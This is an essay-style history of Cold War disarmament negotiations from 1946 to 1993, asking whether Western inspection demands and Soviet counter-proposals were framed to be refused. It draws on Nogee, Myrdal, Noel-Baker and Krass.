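# Were Western inspection demands in the Cold War designed to be refused?

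## The disarmament talks and what "designed to be refused" can mean

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated about disarmament from 1946 to the last years of the Cold War, at first in the United Nations and later in smaller groups or one-on-one. They offered each other plans to give up atomic weapons, cut armies, stop nuclear tests and, around 1960, abolish nearly all national armed forces. For the first fifteen years they agreed on almost nothing of military importance. Most of the plans failed over inspection. Western governments wanted foreign observers inside the Soviet Union to check that it complied, and Soviet governments would not accept them on Western terms. One school of historians and political scientists holds that both sides proposed terms they expected the other to reject, so that they could take credit for seeking peace and blame the other for the failure.

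The suspicion dates from the talks themselves. In July 1961, according to Usachev and Sukhodrev's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, "you are playing with us" and said the American side did not want an agreement.

### Why a disarmament agreement needs inspection

Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Diplomats of the period usually said "control", a looser word that also covered the body that would run the checks.

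A state that keeps its promise to disarm becomes weaker if its rival secretly does not. In *The diplomacy of disarmament*, the political scientist Joseph Nogee (1960) describes the American fear that the West would cut its forces while the Soviet Union quietly kept its own, leaving nothing to deter Soviet expansion. An agreement without checks could also lead to accusations of cheating and leave relations worse than before. But Nogee saw that governments demand verification because they distrust each other, yet need a good deal of trust before they will let inspectors in.

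McCloy told Khrushchev that inspectors who only watch weapons being destroyed cannot work out how many remain unless they know how many the country had to begin with. Suppose a government declares 1,000 bombers and scraps 400 in front of inspectors. If it really had 1,300, it keeps 900 instead of 600, and the inspectors cannot tell. McCloy therefore wanted them to check the remaining weapons as well, which meant searching a country for things its government may have hidden. Khrushchev answered that nobody could find out how many bombs a country had hidden, and that it would be enough to destroy the missiles and aircraft that carry them. McCloy replied that a country could also hide missiles in a forest or in the mountains, and that a single hidden bomb would matter enormously in a disarmed world.

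Negotiators argued about several methods of verification, including on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors check inside a country's territory or facilities. On-site inspection finally came with the missile treaty of 1987. According to a Soviet description reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors land at a point of entry and have up to 24 hours to name the site they want to see, which their hosts do not know in advance. The hosts then have no more than nine hours to get them there, and the inspection lasts up to 24 hours. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, in the Los Angeles Times, lists several kinds of visit under the treaty: a first inspection of the missile bases, another to confirm that a base had closed, others to watch the destruction of missiles, and a permanent presence of inspectors in each country. The article describes on-site inspection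 as oversold and attributes its prominence in the treaty to politics.

A control post is a fixed station for inspectors at a port, railway junction, main road or airfield. The idea is that an army preparing a surprise attack has to move men and supplies through such places, where resident inspectors would notice. How much they would notice depends on how many posts and inspectors there are. At a conference on surprise attack in 1958, the Soviet side offered at most six posts on Soviet territory, each with no more than four officers, half of them Soviet citizens. By Nogee's count, that left twelve foreigners to watch the movements of all land forces in the largest country on earth. Diplomats also used the term for the listening stations of a nuclear test ban. Experts from both blocs recommended about 180 of these around the world, with some thirty specialists at each, plus teams to visit places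 where the instrument readings could have come from either an explosion or an earthquake.

Aerial inspection means photographing a country from aircraft, as President Eisenhower proposed in his "Open Skies" offer of 1955. A government could also accept this method but limit the area it covered. In November 1956 the Soviet Union offered to open a strip reaching 800 kilometres either side of the line between the two alliances in Europe. Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, note that this would have covered much of the Western alliance's defences and little Soviet territory. Saying that one side "accepted inspection" or "refused inspection" therefore tells a reader little without details of where, by whom and how often the inspections would be done.

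### The forums, 1946 to 1993

The United Nations General Assembly set up the first forum, the Atomic Energy Commission, in January 1946, with the members of the Security Council and Canada as its members. The United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own and run the world's production of atomic energy. The Soviet Union responded with a treaty that would simply outlaw the bomb. The commission reported an impasse in May 1948, and a separate commission on conventional arms also failed to reach agreement. The talks stopped in 1950, when Soviet delegates were boycotting both commissions and war was beginning in Korea.

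In January 1952 the Assembly merged the two commissions into a single Disarmament Commission. The new commission achieved nothing in its first two years, and in April 1954 it handed the work to a subcommittee of five: Canada, France, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. The five met in private until September 1957, and most of the decade's serious bargaining took place among them. The Soviet Union, outnumbered four to one, came to resent the arrangement and demanded equal numbers for the two blocs. It got them in 1958 at two conferences of experts. The conference on how to detect nuclear tests reached agreement within two months, while the one on surprise attack ended without a result.

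Political talks on a test ban followed at once. UNODA's *The period of the conference on the discontinuance of Nuclear Weapon tests* (1970) dates the conference between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union from 31 October 1958 to January 1962. The three countries continued the talks in another committee, and in 1963 they banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, a ban that each could monitor without sending inspectors into the others' territory.

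Talks on general disarmament had meanwhile moved to a Ten-Nation Committee, with five members from each alliance, which met in Geneva from March to June 1960. According to the State Department's *Official Report of the U.S. Delegation*, the General Assembly had asked the committee to consider British and Soviet plans from September 1959 for abolishing national armed forces almost entirely. An Eighteen-Nation Committee replaced it in March 1962, adding eight neutral states, but France did not take its seat.

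In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, with inspectors on the ground in both countries. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) calls Soviet consent to this a long-sought breakthrough. The inspections ran until May 2001, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also relied on extensive on-site inspection, as Harahan notes in *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, and extended the practice to well over a hundred states.

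One early exception came in December 1959, when twelve countries, including the two superpowers, agreed to keep Antarctica free of military activity and to give each other's inspectors complete freedom of access there at any time. Nogee attributes the success to the continent's small military importance, which meant that neither side had much to hide there.

Nogee also observes that up to 1960 the powers had seriously discussed an actual verification scheme at most three times: in 1946, at the surprise-attack conference (which he half wants to exclude) and in the test-ban talks. The rest was speeches about aims and bases for future discussion. For most of the period, then, neither side had tested the other's willingness in detail.

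### Inspection first or disarmament first

A long-running disagreement over sequence underlay the individual proposals. Western governments wanted verification in place before anyone gave up a weapon, while Moscow wanted the prohibition first and the checks afterward. Moscow regarded inspection without disarmament as spying.

Two proposals from the late 1940s show the dispute in its simplest form. In 1948 the Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky called on the great powers to cut their forces by a third. The West refused, partly because the proposal included no way to verify the cuts. The next year France proposed that states report their existing forces and let others verify the figures. The Soviet Union refused on the grounds that the plan involved no disarmament and would serve only to collect military secrets.

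In September 1954 Vyshinsky dropped the demand for an immediate and unconditional ban on nuclear weapons, and the dispute shifted to timing. Clemens and Griffiths describe the two positions in the spring of 1955. Under the Western plan, inspectors would be at their posts before each stage of disarmament began, and the next stage would not start until they had reported. Under the Soviet plan, they would arrive "simultaneously" with the start of the stage, and the stages would follow a fixed timetable of six to twelve months whatever the inspectors found. The West also wanted inspectors to be free to enter any installation they needed to see, while the Soviet text limited them to places on an agreed list.

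Both sides had real reasons for their positions. A Western government that gave up its atomic weapons in return for a promise would face a much larger Soviet army with nothing to balance it. A Soviet government that let inspectors in first would reveal its targets while the West still had the bombers to hit them. Soviet secrecy was a military asset, and because America was more open, Moscow had far less to gain from inspecting in return. Nogee, who is unsympathetic to the Soviet case, calls this fear justified. Soviet diplomats also expected any international inspectorate to have a Western majority. Khrushchev told McCloy that he would accept complete inspection, with no veto, under an agreement on complete disarmament: "When there are no weapons, there is also no espionage." McCloy was concerned about the years before that, when there would still be weapons.

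Attempts at compromise went quite far on paper. France suggested in 1956 that the powers carry out, step by step, as much disarmament as they could verify at the time, and no more. In March of that year the Soviet Union proposed setting up the inspecting body a month before the first reductions. In September 1961 the Soviet and American ambassadors to the United Nations, Zorin and Stevenson (1961), submitted a joint text in *Letter dated 20 September 1961 from the Permanent Representatives*. Under it, no new stage would begin until the parties had verified the last one and had the next set of checks ready. Inspectors would have access without veto wherever effective verification required it. But the text ties the extent of the checking to the measures under way in each stage. It does not specify whether inspectors may count the weapons a country keeps, which McCloy had asked about in July.

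This history makes motives hard to infer. Inspection before disarmament protected the West but exposed the Soviet Union, and disarmament before inspection did the opposite. A Western government would therefore have asked for inspection first whether it wanted an agreement or a refusal.

### Four claims inside one phrase

"Designed to be refused" can mean at least four things, and an invented case helps to distinguish them. Suppose Northland, where anyone can buy a map of the military airfields, makes an offer to Southland, which keeps its airfields secret. Both countries would halve their bomber fleets within two years. Before either scrapped any aircraft, each would station two hundred inspectors in the other's country, free to travel anywhere. Southland refuses the offer.

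Perhaps Northland's intelligence service gave the offer one chance in twenty of being accepted, and the government made it anyway because it wanted fewer bombers in the world and had little to lose by asking. This is *expected refusal*, in which the proposer thinks the answer will be no but would honour a yes. A forecast in the files proves only that the government expected a no, since a cynical government would have received the same forecast. Proving that it would have honoured a yes requires signs of preparation, such as money set aside for inspectors, a list of Northland's own bases made ready for visitors, or talks with the legislators who would have to approve the treaty.

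Or Northland may have been glad of the refusal, because its air force wanted to keep every bomber or its foreign ministry wanted the headlines. This is *welcomed refusal*, in which the proposer prefers a no. The evidence for it is a document that ranks the outcomes, such as a paper recommending the offer because a refusal will embarrass Southland, or one warning that half a bomber fleet could not defend the country. The terms may still be honest, since two hundred inspectors may be exactly what the technical staff thought necessary. A government that hoped for a no might also carry out the agreement reluctantly after a yes, because backing out in public would do it more harm.

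Only *engineered refusal*, in which the proposer chooses terms in order to have them refused, fits the literal meaning of "designed". In such a case, Northland's experts report that fifty inspectors at fixed posts would be enough, and a minister raises the figure to two hundred with free movement because Southland might have accepted the fifty. Proving this requires the drafting history, and in particular a stated reason for the change. A harsh term alone is not proof, since governments have other reasons for harsh terms. Nogee believed that both superpowers regularly put unacceptable conditions into attractive plans, but he allowed that some of those conditions may have been bargaining points and that others may have reflected quarrels the proposing government had not settled at home.

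Now suppose Southland unexpectedly says yes. Northland then claims that it also needs limits on Southland's navy, or signs the treaty and lets it fail in the legislature. The best evidence of this *unwillingness to honour a yes* is what a proposer did when the other side accepted or came close to it. Looking for such evidence can be called the acceptance test. A plan for escape written before the answer arrived would also be evidence. But a new government or a new weapon can change a country's interests between the offer and the reply, so one has to ask whether the proposer's reasons for retreat existed before the yes. A failed test also doesn't always show that the person who made the offer was insincere. Nogee thought it questionable whether the American Congress would have gone along with the Baruch Plan had the Soviet Union accepted it, but the negotiators could still have been completely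 sincere.

The four claims can also be true of different people in the same government. Northland's foreign minister may hope the offer will be accepted, while its generals agree to it only because they are sure it will be refused. If they had been less sure, they might have blocked it, in which case the offer depended on both people who meant it and people who did not.

Real governments were divided in much this way. Around 1960 the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, Nathan Twining, told the Secretary of Defense in *Memorandum From Twining to Gates* that a State Department draft on arms control was unsatisfactory in substance and was a negotiating position that should not be treated as policy. McCloy told Khrushchev that he had had to press the military and members of the American Atomic Energy Commission to improve his country's offer on a test ban. Khrushchev said that he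 was under strong pressure from weapons designers who wanted to resume testing. Both men had an interest in presenting themselves as the reasonable party with difficult colleagues, so their words should be discounted somewhat, but Twining was writing to his own side. A memorandum in which a general welcomes a Soviet refusal is good evidence of what that general thought, but to show that the government wanted a refusal, one has to show that whoever settled the terms agreed with him, or find a moment when Soviet acceptance forced the departments to decide.

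## The view that both superpowers made offers they expected to be refused

The view that both superpowers made disarmament offers for propaganda, expecting a refusal, is called the gamesmanship thesis, after John Spanier and Joseph Nogee's *The Politics of Disarmament: A Study in Soviet-American Gamesmanship* (1962). Nogee had already made the argument in his 1960 essay, and *Propaganda and Negotiation*, an article on the Ten-Nation Committee, followed in 1963.

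In the essay, Nogee thought the quarrel over verification readily explained the lack of agreement. He was puzzled that the superpowers had still negotiated for fourteen years. He did not think their leaders were deluding themselves or playing a "coldly cynical game" with public opinion. In his view, some of the efforts had been sincere, but as the governments saw how little chance of agreement there was, each began to use the talks to discredit the other. He therefore used propaganda mainly to explain why the talks continued, and only secondarily to explain why they failed.

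### How the joker works

Spanier and Nogee use the word "joker" for a clause that the other side cannot accept, placed in an otherwise attractive proposal. A government starts with a popular goal, such as banning the bomb, and adds a clause that its rival cannot accept. Because the two are offered as a single plan, the rival rejects both, and the proposer tells the world that its rival is against disarmament altogether. To refuse without seeming to wreck the talks, the rival may make a counterproposal with a joker of its own.

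Nogee's first example is the exchange over the Baruch Plan. Moscow found the American plan intolerable but could not risk looking like the defender of atomic war, so it responded by demanding an immediate and unconditional ban on atomic weapons. The joker, the part meant to ensure refusal, was the lack of any workable inspection. Nogee was sure the Kremlin knew that no American government would give up its bombs on those terms.

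Nogee found a "joker", a condition the other side was expected to refuse, in the American proposal as well. Bernard Baruch's plan required the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto over the punishment of any country that broke the agreement. Moscow's attachment to the veto was well known. Nogee points out that the earlier American plan that Baruch built on had not included this demand and that the verification system did not depend on it. If a country cheated, the Western powers could have acted without the Security Council, under the United Nations Charter's article on self-defence.

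The argument over the size of armies shows how one condition designed to be refused could replace another. The one-third cut that Vyshinsky proposed in 1948 would have preserved the Soviet lead, because the Soviet army was by far the largest and everyone would have cut by the same percentage. In May 1955 Moscow dropped the percentage and accepted almost exactly the ceilings that the West had suggested in 1952: between 1 and 1.5 million men each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. But it now asked all countries to close their bases on foreign soil, which would have broken up the Western alliance.

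In 1956 the United States rejected the ceiling it had once supported and proposed 2.5 million men, with any lower figure to wait until the powers had settled their main political disputes. The American delegate, Harold Stassen, said the old figure had been tied to conditions that Moscow did not accept. In April 1957 Moscow agreed to 2.5 million as a first step, but wanted a commitment to 1.5 million as the second. Nogee estimated that the United States needed at least two million men just to staff its bases around the world, so the second step would have forced it to close many of them anyway. Washington offered 2.1 million and then 1.7 million as later steps, again only if there was political progress. Moscow refused, and the manpower talks deadlocked.

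Judged by the numbers alone, the two sides seemed to be converging. Nogee's explanation is that a government could safely concede a point once it had another clause in place that would prevent agreement.

Nogee found the two sides more evenly matched over nuclear testing. The Soviet Union called for an end to tests in May 1955 and again in April 1957, both times without mentioning verification, on which the West was bound to insist. Then, on 14 June 1957, it agreed to an international commission with control posts on Soviet soil. This put the American government on the defensive, because it wanted to keep testing to develop a "clean" bomb and missiles that could shoot down other missiles. Washington accepted the Soviet idea in principle, but in July it added the condition that the parties also stop producing fissile material for weapons (the uranium and plutonium used in bombs), under inspection.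 President Eisenhower had proposed such a halt in March 1956 without making it a condition of a test ban. Nogee calls the new condition the American joker, since Moscow was well known to object to foreign control over its atomic production.

None of these American jokers was the demand for inspection itself. The veto clause concerned punishment, and the clause on armies concerned political settlements. The halt in fissile production would have brought inspectors into Soviet plants, but it was a separate obligation added to a test ban that already had verification. Nogee treats the general Western demand for verification as a real obstacle, whereas Soviet officials called it a trick. In 1959 the Soviet government said that "inflated control requirements", especially control before disarmament, amounted to blocking any solution.

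A Western plan that put inspection first does resemble a joker. The goal was popular, Soviet refusal was close to certain, and refusing made Moscow look as though it had something to hide. Nogee calls resistance to control the Achilles heel of Soviet propaganda. Soviet proposals for bans without inspection and for the removal of foreign bases gave Moscow similar advantages. But Nogee's examples do not show that Western governments asked for inspection because Moscow would refuse it.

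### Who was listening

A government could benefit from an offer that its rival refused, because many other people were listening. Nogee puts world opinion first, particularly in the neutral countries of Asia and Africa. After the first hydrogen bomb tests, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, warned the great powers that other peoples were not indifferent to the arms race. In 1954 India raised the danger of radiation in the Disarmament Commission, and people from the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested its bombs, petitioned the United Nations. General Assembly resolutions were not binding, but both superpowers were competing for the allegiance of its members and regarded a vote of disapproval as a serious defeat. Nogee noticed that Soviet delegates gave much the same long, hostile speeches in every United Nations body, whatever its purpose, and concluded that they were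 addressing the public rather than the other delegates. *The Neutralist World and Disarmament Negotiations* (Nogee 1965) describes the neutral states' seats on the Eighteen-Nation Committee as the culmination of their growing influence in the United Nations.

Allies were another audience. The CIA's *Memorandum for General Smith from FNJ* summarises an American staff study of a disarmament offer made jointly by three Western powers. Moscow seemed to regard the offer as psychological warfare and showed no sign of changing its position. According to the study, the offer nevertheless succeeded in reassuring Europeans about American intentions and began to break the Soviet "near-monopoly" on peace propaganda. It also had some appeal in the Near East, India and Latin America, though people there were sceptical about the whole great-power quarrel. The study shows that officials knew a refused offer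 could still bring benefits, but it was written afterward and does not prove that anyone made the offer to gain them.

Domestic opinion also mattered, especially in the West. In *Getting From Some to More*, a paper for the State Department's training institute, the American naval captain Richard Davis (1986) observed that Western publics wanted to be rid of nuclear weapons but expected the Soviets to cheat. Talks without an agreement suited both feelings, because people could see their governments trying and nobody had to decide whether to trust Moscow. Davis thought the Soviet Union used its offers to divide Western governments from one another and from their own citizens. He stated the gamesmanship thesis bluntly, arguing that both superpowers publicly proposed things that each knew the other would not accept, and then accused each other of intransigence.

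A government that distrusts its rival may well prefer to have its disarmament offer refused. If it makes no offer, it leaves the rival's peace campaign unanswered. If it makes an offer and the rival accepts, it gets the credit but has to disarm, with the risk that the rival will cheat. If the rival refuses, it gets much of the credit and keeps all its weapons. This works only if the audience doesn't recognise the clause meant to provoke the refusal, which favours clauses that sound reasonable or technical. The rival must also actually refuse, so the government has good reason to choose a clause it is very sure the rival will reject.

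### Myrdal's charge of complicity

Alva Myrdal represented neutral Sweden on the disarmament committee in Geneva for twelve years and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1982. Her book *The Game of Disarmament: How the United States and Russia Run the Arms Race* (1976) describes the joker in much the same way as Spanier and Nogee do. *Let's Fake a Deal!* (Darnovsky, 1982), an essay for an anti-nuclear newspaper, quotes a passage in which Myrdal writes that both sides offered sweeping plans but "would be careful to see to it" that these contained unacceptable conditions.

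Spanier and Nogee describe a contest between the superpowers, in which one gains when the other refuses. But Myrdal sees the two as playing together against the rest of the world, as Joseph Kruzel put it in a review of *The Game of Disarmament*. In her view, both want to keep their weapons and their dominance, and the failure of the talks serves both. Kaldor (2026), in *The relevance of Alva Myrdal to our current conundrum*, recalls a favourite image of Myrdal's, two Vikings bound together by a belt and destined to fight a duel. Kaldor, who had worked under Myrdal in the 1960s, believes the idea of an arms race as a "mutual enterprise" is even more relevant today.

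Myrdal had set out some of this reasoning nine years before the book, in *New Roads to Disarmament* (Myrdal, 1967). Of the measures then under discussion in Geneva, the superpowers were actively promoting only a treaty to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. That treaty would not have required them to give anything up, unlike a complete test ban, an end to the production of fissile material for weapons, or limits on missiles and missile defences. She called this choice of priorities a riddle, not yet a conspiracy, and also mentioned ordinary security motives for it, such as the Soviet wish to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands.

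By 1976 Alva Myrdal had become more critical. She had welcomed the partial test ban of 1963 as a first step toward ending all tests, but testing continued underground, and in retrospect she gave the treaty some credit "as a public health measure". She dismissed the strategic arms agreements of the 1970s as "a mutually agreed continuation of the arms race". In her Nobel lecture, *Disarmament, Technology and the Growth in Violence* (1982), she accused the great powers of building a "wall of silence" against the influence of small ones.

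Myrdal's version of the thesis needs a different test from Spanier and Nogee's. If Spanier and Nogee are right, a superpower should be dismayed when its rival accepts an offer. Myrdal's account is compatible with any number of signed treaties, provided that the superpowers gave up little by signing them. Her charge is harder to refute because how much they gave up in each treaty is a matter of judgement.

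Reviewers at the time noticed how evenly Myrdal spread the blame. The Kirkus review of *The Game of Disarmament* reported that she held the superpowers equally responsible, although she also maintained that the United States had started the build-up and had sabotaged several openings for disarmament. Kruzel complained of "a tale of unrelieved U.S.-Soviet perfidy" with no dilemmas. His most serious objection was that she virtually set aside the contrast between Soviet secrecy and American openness, which in his view limited the possible agreements more than perhaps anything else. This is a good objection, because a country that would lose far more from inspection than the other may refuse it without any collusion between them.

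Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British prime minister Harold Macmillan, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1989 that many people would think the failure to ban all nuclear tests fully justified Myrdal's charge. He put most of the blame on weapons designers and military officials who kept finding objections whatever their leaders wanted. His most striking evidence comes from the test-ban talks that President Carter began in the late 1970s. Carter's chief negotiator, Herbert York, later described how a British defence scientist coordinated spoiling tactics with American officials determined to prevent a ban. The complicity in this case was between officials of two allied countries, who were working against Carter's declared policy.

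### What a pattern of proposals can prove

Nogee had to work from speeches, published plans and United Nations records because the papers in which the two governments settled their terms were still secret. The public record could show that a clause was unacceptable and that the proposer must have known it, but not why the proposer had included it. Nogee often implies that the refusals were engineered. But after allowing for bargaining points and unsettled quarrels inside governments, he falls back on the claim that the jokers prevented agreement all the same, which would be true even if nobody had intended that effect.

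The Soviet demand to remove foreign bases is as hard to interpret as the Western demand that inspection come before disarmament. A Soviet general with no interest in propaganda would have wanted American bases near his country's borders removed, and an American general would have wanted to keep them. Even if each government had asked only for what its generals thought necessary, the public would have seen attractive goals, impossible conditions and mutual accusations.

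Nogee was at his best when he explained why some clauses are more suspicious than others. He argued that the United States could have dropped the veto clause without weakening the Baruch Plan. A clause that the proposer does not need, and knows its rival will reject, is harder to explain as a security requirement. For the test ban, he relied on timing, since the American government tied the ban to a halt in fissile production only after Moscow had accepted control posts. But a government that expected to lose from a test ban on its own might reasonably have asked for something in return. Such a government would have been a reluctant negotiator and might have welcomed a refusal, but it need not have added the condition to get one.

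Declassified papers on the proposal to halt production of fissile material support both readings. The National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are* concludes that the proposal was "integral to Cold War propaganda and diplomatic campaigns" and that the strength of American support for it depended on military considerations.

The thesis is also hard to test against concessions. If a government keeps its unacceptable clause, the clause counts as a joker, and if it drops the clause, Nogee can say that the joker had outlived its usefulness and look for the next one. The United States officially abandoned its demand for a fissile halt early in 1959, which left effective verification as its only condition for a test ban. Nogee allowed that the test-ban talks might be an exception to the dominance of propaganda, but he gave no rule for telling a real concession from a switch to a new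 joker.

A weaker, related claim avoids some of these difficulties. *The purposes of arms control* (2018), in the Texas National Security Review, argues that states often use negotiations to advance "their own competitive agendas, all in the name of peace". But a government can compete by securing a treaty that restricts its rival more than itself, and in that case it wants its offer accepted. Evidence that a government sought an advantage is therefore not enough to show that it hoped for a refusal.

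The events of 1986 show how easily outside observers could misjudge a proposal. Early that year Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in three stages. According to the National Security Archive, he always believed that the West had dismissed the programme as propaganda, and he complained about this to visiting members of Congress in April. In June Davis wrote that "each side is playing arms control as theater", but added that nobody in the West knew for certain whether Soviet leaders would compromise. The missile treaty, which included on-site inspections, followed in December 1987.

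## The views that only one side was insincere

Spanier, Nogee and Myrdal blamed both superpowers, but most people involved in the talks blamed only one. The Press' *Soviet Arms Plan* (1957) reports that in May 1957 the New York Times called the latest Soviet proposals "so patently dishonest as to merit curt rejection". On 27 August, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Fifty-First Meeting* (1957), a Soviet delegate in London read out a government statement accusing Western leaders of playing a "double game". According to the statement, these leaders could not openly reject disarmament because their own peoples wanted it, so they held talks to hide their preparations for war.

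Historians and officials have used each accusation to explain the talks as a whole. In one account, Western governments sincerely wanted inspection, and Soviet secrecy prevented an agreement. In the other, Western governments asked for inspection because they did not want to disarm.

### Open and closed societies

Bernhard Bechhoefer's *Postwar Negotiations for Arms Control* (1961) is one of the most comprehensive early histories of the talks from the American side. According to a biographical note in a later book by Wainhouse and Bechhoefer, he was a former State Department official who had advised American disarmament delegations. He therefore had inside knowledge of the American side but knew the Soviet side only through the negotiations.

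The main argument for the sincerity of Western demands is that a closed society can hide violations that an open one cannot. If the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop building bombers but allowed no inspections, an American president who wanted to cheat would need money from Congress and aircraft from private companies, and thousands of workers would know. A senator or a journalist would eventually find out, and the Soviet embassy would then learn of it too. A Soviet leader could order the same aircraft from a state factory in a closed city, and no newspaper would report it. Without inspections, the treaty would in practice bind only the United States.

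The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* applies this argument to the missile talks late in the Cold War. In its account, democratic politics forces Washington to comply, and Moscow can check on it by following the American media, public debate and congressional hearings. Washington has no such assurance about Moscow. Allan Krass's *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists some of the material open to a Soviet analyst, including the defence secretary's annual report, the president's budget documents, and trade journals whose articles and advertisements described new weapons in detail. Much of this was inaccurate, but Soviet intelligence could still learn far more from it as a whole than American analysts could from Soviet publications.

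Moscow's secrecy predated the disarmament talks. When Soviet negotiators finally gave the Americans official figures for Soviet heavy bombers and missile launchers in the late 1970s, the head of the Soviet delegation told them that this had "just repealed four hundred years of Russian history".

Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's special assistant for disarmament, also used the argument in private. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 274th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956) records him telling the president and his senior advisers on 26 January 1956 that it would be better to have no agreement unless the Soviet Union "opens up" and the United States gains strong assurance against a surprise attack. The alternative was a treaty that capped American forces but left the Soviet Union outside the cap. He wanted an inspection force of thirty to forty thousand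 people, and justified that number with figures on the Soviet bloc's area, borders, airfields, rail junctions and seaports. The meeting was top secret, so he had no public to impress, which is good evidence that he believed what he said.

Western demands could be sincere whatever Moscow intended, so the claim that Soviet offers were propaganda needs its own evidence. Some writers have looked for that evidence in Soviet doctrine. According to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control*, Lenin regarded voluntary disarmament as a pacifist illusion and thought revolutionaries should disarm their enemies by force. Soviet diplomats nevertheless began calling for large-scale disarmament in 1922.

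In *Arms Control and Soviet Grand Strategy*, written at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, Pilat (1988) called the Soviet responses to American plans in the 1940s and 1950s "unverifiable by design". One such plan was Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" proposal of December 1953, to put atomic material to peaceful use through an international agency. The Soviet Union objected that most of the material would still go into bombs, and pressed instead for a pledge by the great powers not to use nuclear weapons. In Pilat's view, such counter-proposals would have weakened the American nuclear threat and shifted the military balance to conventional forces, where the Soviet Union was stronger.

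But Pilat also saw that this reasoning doesn't settle whether the Soviet proposals were sincere. Because such proposals favoured the Soviet Union, Moscow may have meant them seriously and been content if Washington had agreed. They may also have been mere propaganda.

The open-society argument has weaknesses too. It shows that the West needed some way of checking on the Soviet Union, but not that it needed forty thousand inspectors or access to every installation. The United States was also less open than the argument implies. It built its first atomic bombs without most members of Congress knowing. When a senator suggested that Americans would not want communists in their defence plants, the former CIA director William Colby doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would like "Soviet colonels walking through their secret skunk works". If Washington had secrets it would not show to inspectors,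 it had not expected to grant some of the access it was demanding.

Western writers also overstated how completely Moscow refused. *Disarmament*, a 1962 article in the American magazine The New Leader, refers to the Soviet Union's "flat refusal to accept any form of inspection", although Moscow had been offering control posts since 1955. Krass's SIPRI study cites a compilation of the negotiating record in which six of nine Soviet verification proposals included some intrusive monitoring, compared with twenty of twenty-two American ones. Krass discounts a few of the Soviet offers because they were part of plans for general and complete disarmament, which had no chance of acceptance. Even so, it was wrong to say that Moscow never offered inspection. The New Leader article also treats the Soviet refusal as having "vastly simplified" a very complicated problem for the West. Someone could sincerely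 believe that the Soviet Union had to accept inspection and still be relieved when it refused.

### Control without disarmament

Philip Noel-Baker, a British Labour politician who had worked on disarmament at the League of Nations, published *The Arms Race* in 1958 and won the Nobel Peace Prize the next year. In his Nobel lecture, *Peace and the Arms Race*, which drew on the book, Noel-Baker (1959) recalled that in 1952 the Western governments had declared their goal to be an "open and substantially disarmed world" in which no state could start a war. About three years later they stopped discussing comprehensive disarmament and turned to partial measures. During those talks, the powers produced supersonic bombers, intermediate-range missiles and nuclear-powered submarines.

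Noel-Baker doubted that technical problems had caused the retreat. He quoted the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga: "Technical difficulties are political objections in uniform." His model was the world disarmament conference of 1932, which he thought could have succeeded if Britain had supported an American plan for deep cuts. Stanley Baldwin, the deputy prime minister, wanted to go further than the plan but narrowly lost the argument in cabinet. A British admiral then told the conference that battleships were "more precious than rubies" to those who had them. By Noel-Baker's account, the British government wrecked the conference to protect its battleships, even though some of its members sincerely supported disarmament.

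He did not, however, think inspection itself was a trick. He wanted general and complete control of every means of preparing for war, and complained that the West would not offer enough disarmament to go with it. The Soviet government was harsher, claiming that the West demanded control in order to avoid disarmament and gather intelligence.

The Soviet government's statement of August 1957, in the United Nations record, accused Western governments of focusing on control to draw attention away from actual cuts. It objected to a new Western proposal for inspection flights over the whole of the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union, arguing that American commanders were preparing to bomb Soviet industrial and communications centres and wanted aerial photographs to locate them exactly. The proposal also left out countries that had American bases but did not belong to NATO, so Soviet aircraft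 would not have been able to photograph those bases. A second Western offer covered the Arctic, where Moscow said there was nothing useful to see.

Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet delegate to the test-ban talks, compared discussing control before agreeing to disarm to arguing over how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still alive in the woods. He said the two sides would quarrel over brands of mothballs and never shoot the bear. Krass's SIPRI study gives the natural American reply, that it is sensible to find out whether any mothballs work before going hunting.

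The espionage argument rests on a real technical difficulty, which is that the same photograph of an airfield can be used to check compliance with a treaty and to aim a bomb. According to Krass, by 1955 the United States had all the weapons it needed to attack Soviet nuclear forces, but lacked accurate and complete information about where those forces were. Open Skies would have provided that information. Krass also found solid evidence that American leaders feared a Soviet surprise attack, and he concluded that the proposal served both to find targets and to guard against such an attack.

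In its 1957 statement, the Soviet Union rejected flights over the whole country for the time being, but said the obstacles to them would disappear once states had banned nuclear weapons, cut their forces and closed their foreign bases.

Some of the best evidence for the second account comes from later, in the strategic arms talks that began in 1969. One possible measure was a ban on missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wrote that President Nixon had told the delegation to raise on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed such a ban. Smith thought Nixon must have known that the condition had "little or no chance" of acceptance. This looks like a demand designed to be refused, but the evidence rests on Smith's judgment of what Nixon knew and concerns one weapon many years after the talks of the 1950s.

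The weakest point in Noel-Baker's case is the hidden stockpile. He accepted that a disloyal government could keep ten or twenty per cent of its bombs in a concrete hideout that no inspector would ever find, and he called this the crux of the deadlock. That gives Western governments an honest reason for retreating from comprehensive disarmament. His solution, which Khrushchev also urged on McCloy, was to abolish the aircraft and missiles that deliver the bombs. Noel-Baker argued that nobody could build or test these without United Nations inspectors finding out. But this would require letting inspectors go almost anywhere, and McCloy's objection that a country can hide missiles too would still apply.

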